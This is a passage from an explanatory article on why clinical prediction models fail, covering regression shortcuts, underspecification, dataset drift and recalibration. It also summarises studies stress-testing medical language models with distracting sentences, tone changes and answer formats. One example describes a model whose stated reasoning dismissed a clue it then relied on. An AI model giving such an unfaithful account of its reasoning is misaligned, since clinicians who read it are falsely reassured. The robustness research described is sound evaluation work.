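A linear model can also be fragile if it has many inputs, because small errors add up. If every input is wrong by 0.1 in the direction that raises the risk, the log-odds rise by 0.1 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The rise is only 0.2 for a model with ten weights of 0.2, but it is 10 for a model with 5,000 pixels that each have a weight of 0.02, which is enough to turn a risk of 1% into more than 99%. Random errors would mostly cancel out, so a rise that large would take deliberate tampering or a fault that affects the whole image.

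Points scores also change abruptly at their cut-offs, such as the age of 65 in CURB-65.

### Shortcuts

The best-known medical shortcuts come from chest X-rays. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that neural networks could tell almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. Pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals' images than in others', so a network could predict it partly by recognising the hospital. One of Rudin's examples, the network that picked up on the word "portable", had a similar fault. Such a network can do well on new images from the same hospitals and worse elsewhere.

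Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, looked for shortcuts in newer models that read both text and images. They picked 175 questions from a medical journal's image quizzes that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the picture. GPT-5 got 66% right with the picture and 38% without it, when random guessing would give 20%. The model may have memorised some of the questions, which are public, or picked the diagnosis that usually goes with a given set of options. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score without the picture fell to 20%.

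These results show that the quiz overstates how well the models read images, but they don't show that GPT-5 fails to use a picture when it has one. Shuffling the answer options lowered its score only when the picture was missing. In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the pictures in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. They acknowledge that some of the new pictures may have been harder to read.

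Linear models learn shortcuts too. The pneumonia regression treated asthma as protective, and the first version of the brain-injury model used diagnoses that other hospitals had already written in the notes. A regression on five bedside measurements is unlikely to learn which scanner a hospital uses, because none of its inputs identifies the scanner, but a regression on every pixel of an image could. The protection therefore comes from the choice of inputs. Readable weights help only if the shortcut has its own input and someone finds that input suspicious.

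### Equally accurate models that behave differently

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) examines a neural network that predicts sudden kidney injury from hospital records. The network detected 55.8% of episodes up to 48 hours in advance, and 90.2% of those that led to dialysis. Critics asked whether the associations it had learned matched human physiology or came from patterns created by night staffing or the timing of ward rounds. The paper concludes that the question has no single answer, because networks that do equally well on the usual test can differ in how much they rely on such patterns. If a hospital changed its ward rounds, one of these networks might still work and another might not, and the original test would not have shown which.

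Logistic regression avoids one source of this problem, because its solution does not depend on a random start. But the developer's choice of inputs can have a similar effect. The sums 0.8 × urea and 0.8 × creatinine, with both tests in standard deviations, are interchangeable only while the two tests rise together. In a dehydrated patient, urea may rise much more than creatinine:

| | Result, above average | Added to the log-odds | Risk, if 5% with average results |
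|---|---|---|---|
| Model with urea | 3 | 2.4 | 37% |
| Model with creatinine | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7% |

If few patients in the test data were dehydrated, both models could have the same AUC. With readable weights, a kidney specialist can still see which test a model uses and predict which patients it will misjudge.

### Language models and small changes in wording

Fragility is most visible in language models, because the text they read can vary in many ways without any change in the patient. The table gives results from six studies. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) and *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant sentences to exam questions. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed patients' tone and gender. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology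 beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) had patients contradict their test results. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) had relatives play down the symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) varied the form of the answer.

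| Study | Change | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vishwanath and colleagues | One irrelevant sentence | Proprietary models | Accuracy fell by about 4% on average |
| Vishwanath and colleagues | One irrelevant sentence | General open models | Accuracy fell by about 11% on average |
| Hong and colleagues | A sentence chosen to mislead | Nine open models | Accuracy fell by 19 to 32 points |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | More emotional or colloquial wording | GPT-4o | Accuracy fell by 10 points |
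| Shen and colleagues | Patient contradicts the findings | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek | Reversed 27%, 10% and 6% of correct judgements |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Relatives play down symptoms | ChatGPT Health | Advice shifted in 13% of borderline cases, up from 3% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | A letter instead of free text | GPT-5.2, on one asthma case | Correct in 4 of 25 runs, down from 25 of 25 |

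The irrelevant sentences are the clearest test, because no doctor would use them to make a diagnosis. In one question, a man smells of alcohol and slurs his speech, and his aunt mentions a friend who carries sweets for low blood sugar. GPT-4o diagnosed low blood sugar. Stronger models were harder to distract, and those trained to reason before answering did best. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

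Hong and colleagues found larger effects partly because, for each question, they generated many distracting sentences and kept the one that most misled another model. They also tested only fairly small models. In one example, the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. The model's written reasoning called the parrot a red herring, but the model then used it as a clue and chose "teardrop cells". A doctor who read that reasoning would have been falsely reassured.

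Tone is harder to judge, since a more anxious account may contain real information. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on cases where most physicians gave the same advice before and after the rewording. Averaged across all the rewordings, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. MedGemma, a medical model, lost only 1.3 points but was the least accurate to begin with. Individual physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, partly because the cases were chosen for the stability of physicians' advice. The models tested were older ones.

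A shift in advice is not always a mistake. Of the 32 responses that changed after relatives played down the symptoms, 30 were still clinically acceptable. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found no significant effect of a patient's race or sex, though their study was too small to rule one out. Their most worrying result concerned a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis message in all 16 versions of his case without laboratory results but in none of the 16 that included normal results, even though normal blood tests do not make a suicidal patient safer.

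The form of the answer can matter as much as the wording of the question. In the asthma case, GPT-5.2 consistently recommended emergency care in its own words but usually picked a less urgent option when it had to answer with a letter. Two Claude models were correct in both formats. In a second experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran six models on Ramaswamy and colleagues' original cases. The models appeared to underrate 17% of emergencies in the original format, 50% when they answered patient-style messages freely, and 21% when they answered the same messages with a letter. Many of the free answers told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high, but the researchers scored this advice as too slow. The experiment cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the researchers scored it, but it shows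 that a failure rate from one format is unreliable.

### Whether newer models still have the fault

Some newer models are very consistent. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports average consistency scores of 0.93 to 0.97 out of 1 when the models answered questions about bird flu repeatedly and in five different wordings. But measures of similar meaning can miss a crucial word. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* that common ones may rate "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" as close. They tested 16 open models on rewordings whose meaning they had checked more strictly, and found that medical training did not reliably make a model more stable.

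Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and four open models on conversations between triage nurses and patients. They measured agreement with the correct urgency level on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude scored 0.70 when it read a completed record. When the models read a conversation in stages and chose when to decide, the best scored 0.30, while three clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94 on the same 50 cases. Changing the order of the exchanges altered every model's agreement at every stage, but deleting later exchanges made almost no difference. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning did not help GPT-5.5 or Claude.

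So models in 2026 could still react to irrelevant details and fail to use relevant evidence. Irrelevant sentences do less harm to stronger models, but none of these studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

The studies also did not include a regression on the same cases. The patient's tone and the order of the conversation are not inputs to a regression, so they cannot affect its result once someone has filled in the inputs. If a language model fills them in, as in the brain-injury project, a misleading sentence can still cause a wrong answer to one of the five questions, but that error changes the log-odds by at most that question's weight.

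However, a stable model can still perform poorly. A formula that gave every patient the same risk, for example, would ignore relevant details as well as irrelevant ones. Shen and colleagues tested a compressed model that reversed only 5% of its correct judgements when patients contradicted the findings, fewer than GPT-5, but it extracted far less clinical information from noisy histories than its full-sized counterpart.

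### Regression and neural models over time

The fairest comparison under dataset shift tests both kinds of model on the same patients over several years. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues made this comparison at Stanford in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023). They trained models on hospital admissions from 2009 to 2012 and tested them on admissions up to 2021. One model was a logistic regression with yes-or-no inputs for the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results in each patient's record. The other used a neural network trained to predict the next day's codes in patients' records. The network summarised each patient in 800 numbers, and a logistic regression estimated the risk from those numbers.

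The table shows how much AUC each model lost over time. The figures for intensive care and readmission compare 2017–2021 with the training years, and the figures for long stays are averages of the losses in both later periods.

| Outcome | Regression on the records | Neural network and regression |
|---|---|---|
| Stay of a week or more | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Transfer to intensive care | 8.0% | 3.3% |
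| Readmission within 30 days | 4.4% | 7.3% |

The neural version held up better over time on two outcomes and worse on the third. It also ranked patients better on every outcome except readmission, in both the early and the late years. Calibration results were mixed, and the neural version was sometimes worse. This is good evidence that regression doesn't always hold up better over time, although it comes from one medical centre.

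Comparisons of calibration are also mixed. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a readmission study in which regression kept a calibration slope close to the ideal of 1 on later patients, while tree-based models made slightly too extreme predictions, with slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. In another study it describes, boosted trees and neural networks had slopes of 0.98 and 0.99. In a third, on deaths among dialysis patients, regression had a slope as high as 1.57. As *Perioperative risk scores* explains, a slope above 1 means that predictions are too modest, so this regression underestimated the differences in risk between patients.

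Simple scores also become less reliable over time. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* cites EuroSCORE, whose calibration drifted as the patients having heart surgery changed.

### Linearity and the choice of inputs

Guo and colleagues' experiment helps separate the effect of a linear formula from the effect of its inputs. Both models ended in a logistic regression, so the difference in decay came from the inputs to each regression. The comparison was much the same when they replaced the regressions with boosted trees. The regression on the records was linear, but it had far more inputs than a bedside score and relied on how staff recorded each diagnosis and test.

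*Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* describes models that predict illness from diagnosis codes. Their performance declined slightly over the years and then fell sharply in October 2015, when the records switched from ICD-9 disease codes to ICD-10. Suppose a regression has a weight of 0.8 on the old code for diabetes. After the switch, nobody enters that code, so the regression treats every new diabetic patient as if she did not have diabetes. The switch would not affect a score for which the doctor directly enters whether the patient has diabetes.

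| Problem | What linearity contributes | What a few well-measured inputs contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial changes to the input | The effect of each change is known in advance | There is no wording or formatting to vary |
| Shortcuts | No protection, though a suspicious weight may be visible | Fewer hidden clues to the hospital or the treatment |
| Equally accurate models | One solution for a given dataset and set of inputs | Less overlap, so fewer interchangeable models |
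| Changes in patients or records | No protection | Fewer codes and measurements that can change |

A small neural network with the same five bedside inputs would have most of the benefits in the last column. It would lack the guarantee about trivial changes, but its developers could test it across nearly the whole range of plausible patients because it has so few inputs.

Short models also have a weakness, because when one input changes they have few others to rely on. If a hospital starts measuring urea differently, a score with five inputs may lose much of its information about the kidneys, while a longer model might still have creatinine and several diagnoses. With so few inputs, each one also has to be recorded reliably. Two doctors may disagree about whether a patient is confused, and the score will then give two different risks.

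### Safeguards that do not require readable weights

Hospitals can guard against many input errors without inspecting a model's weights. The simplest safeguard is a range check, which would reject a temperature of 98.6 °C before it reached the model. It would miss 39.7 typed for 37.9, since both are plausible. Comparing a new value with the patient's last few readings might catch that error, but it would also flag some real fevers.

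Free text has no obvious range to check, but Hong and colleagues built a similar check for it. Their program finds the sentence that most influences a language model's answer and blocks that sentence if the model's internal signals suggest it doesn't fit the rest of the case. On questions with misleading sentences, accuracy rose by 17 to 23 points in three models. On ordinary questions it fell by about 2 points, partly because the program sometimes blocks an unusual sentence that contains an important finding. The method needs access to the model's inner workings, so a hospital could not add it to a product it can use only through a vendor.

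Developers can use stress tests to look for faults before releasing a model. For a language model, they can reword each case, reorder it and add irrelevant remarks. They should vary one thing at a time and try several answer formats, since Fraile Navarro and colleagues got very different failure rates from the same cases. Also giving the altered cases to physicians, as Gourabathina and colleagues did, helps to distinguish trivial changes from those that should affect the advice. For the kidney-injury network, a useful test would be to shift the recorded times of blood tests and see whether the predicted risks change.

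After release, staff need to monitor calibration as well as the AUC. *Validation is not enough* reports that calibration drifted in several deployed systems while their AUCs remained acceptable. Missing data, late results and changes in which inputs were available often gave earlier warning, and were more closely linked to the drift than changes in the patients. These signals are useful because outcomes take time to collect. If a model predicts an average risk of 10% and the true rate rises to 13%, a hospital needs about 840 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the model predicts death within a year, the hospital must also wait a year for those patients' outcomes.

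Readable weights make it easier to trace a shift in a model's predictions to its inputs. If the average predicted risk jumps, an analyst can multiply the change in each input's average by that input's weight and see which input accounts for most of the jump. With a neural network, she would have to compare the old and new inputs and rerun the model with some of them restored to their old values.

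Once staff find a drift, they can often correct it locally with two numbers:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

A hospital can recalibrate a risk model by multiplying the log-odds of each predicted risk by a number b and adding a number a, with both chosen to fit its own recent patients. If a is −0.5 and b is 0.8, a predicted risk of 35% becomes 27%. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* uses this method, known as Platt scaling, because it suits small datasets. It works equally well on a points score, a neural network or any other model that produces a probability.

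*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a random forest that predicted which thyroid cancers would resist treatment. At a second hospital, its AUC was still close to 0.90, but its calibration slope was only 0.30, and only about 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted. Recalibrating the model with two new numbers might correct the predicted risks.

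They cannot repair a poor ranking, such as one caused by a code that nobody enters any more. In that case, developers have to translate the code, add new inputs or refit the model. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* notes that a complete refit is usually not the first choice, because the new dataset is often small and the model may fit chance patterns in it.

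Updating a model also becomes harder once doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of death without extra care, and the staff respond so well that only 15 die. Judged by the records, the model will appear to have predicted twice as many deaths as it should have. If the hospital recalibrates it on those records, it will give similar patients a risk of about 15%, and the staff may withhold the care that kept the earlier ones alive. This would repeat the asthma mistake, and it could happen with any model. To avoid it, the hospital has to record which patients received extra care because of a prediction and account for that care before changing the model.
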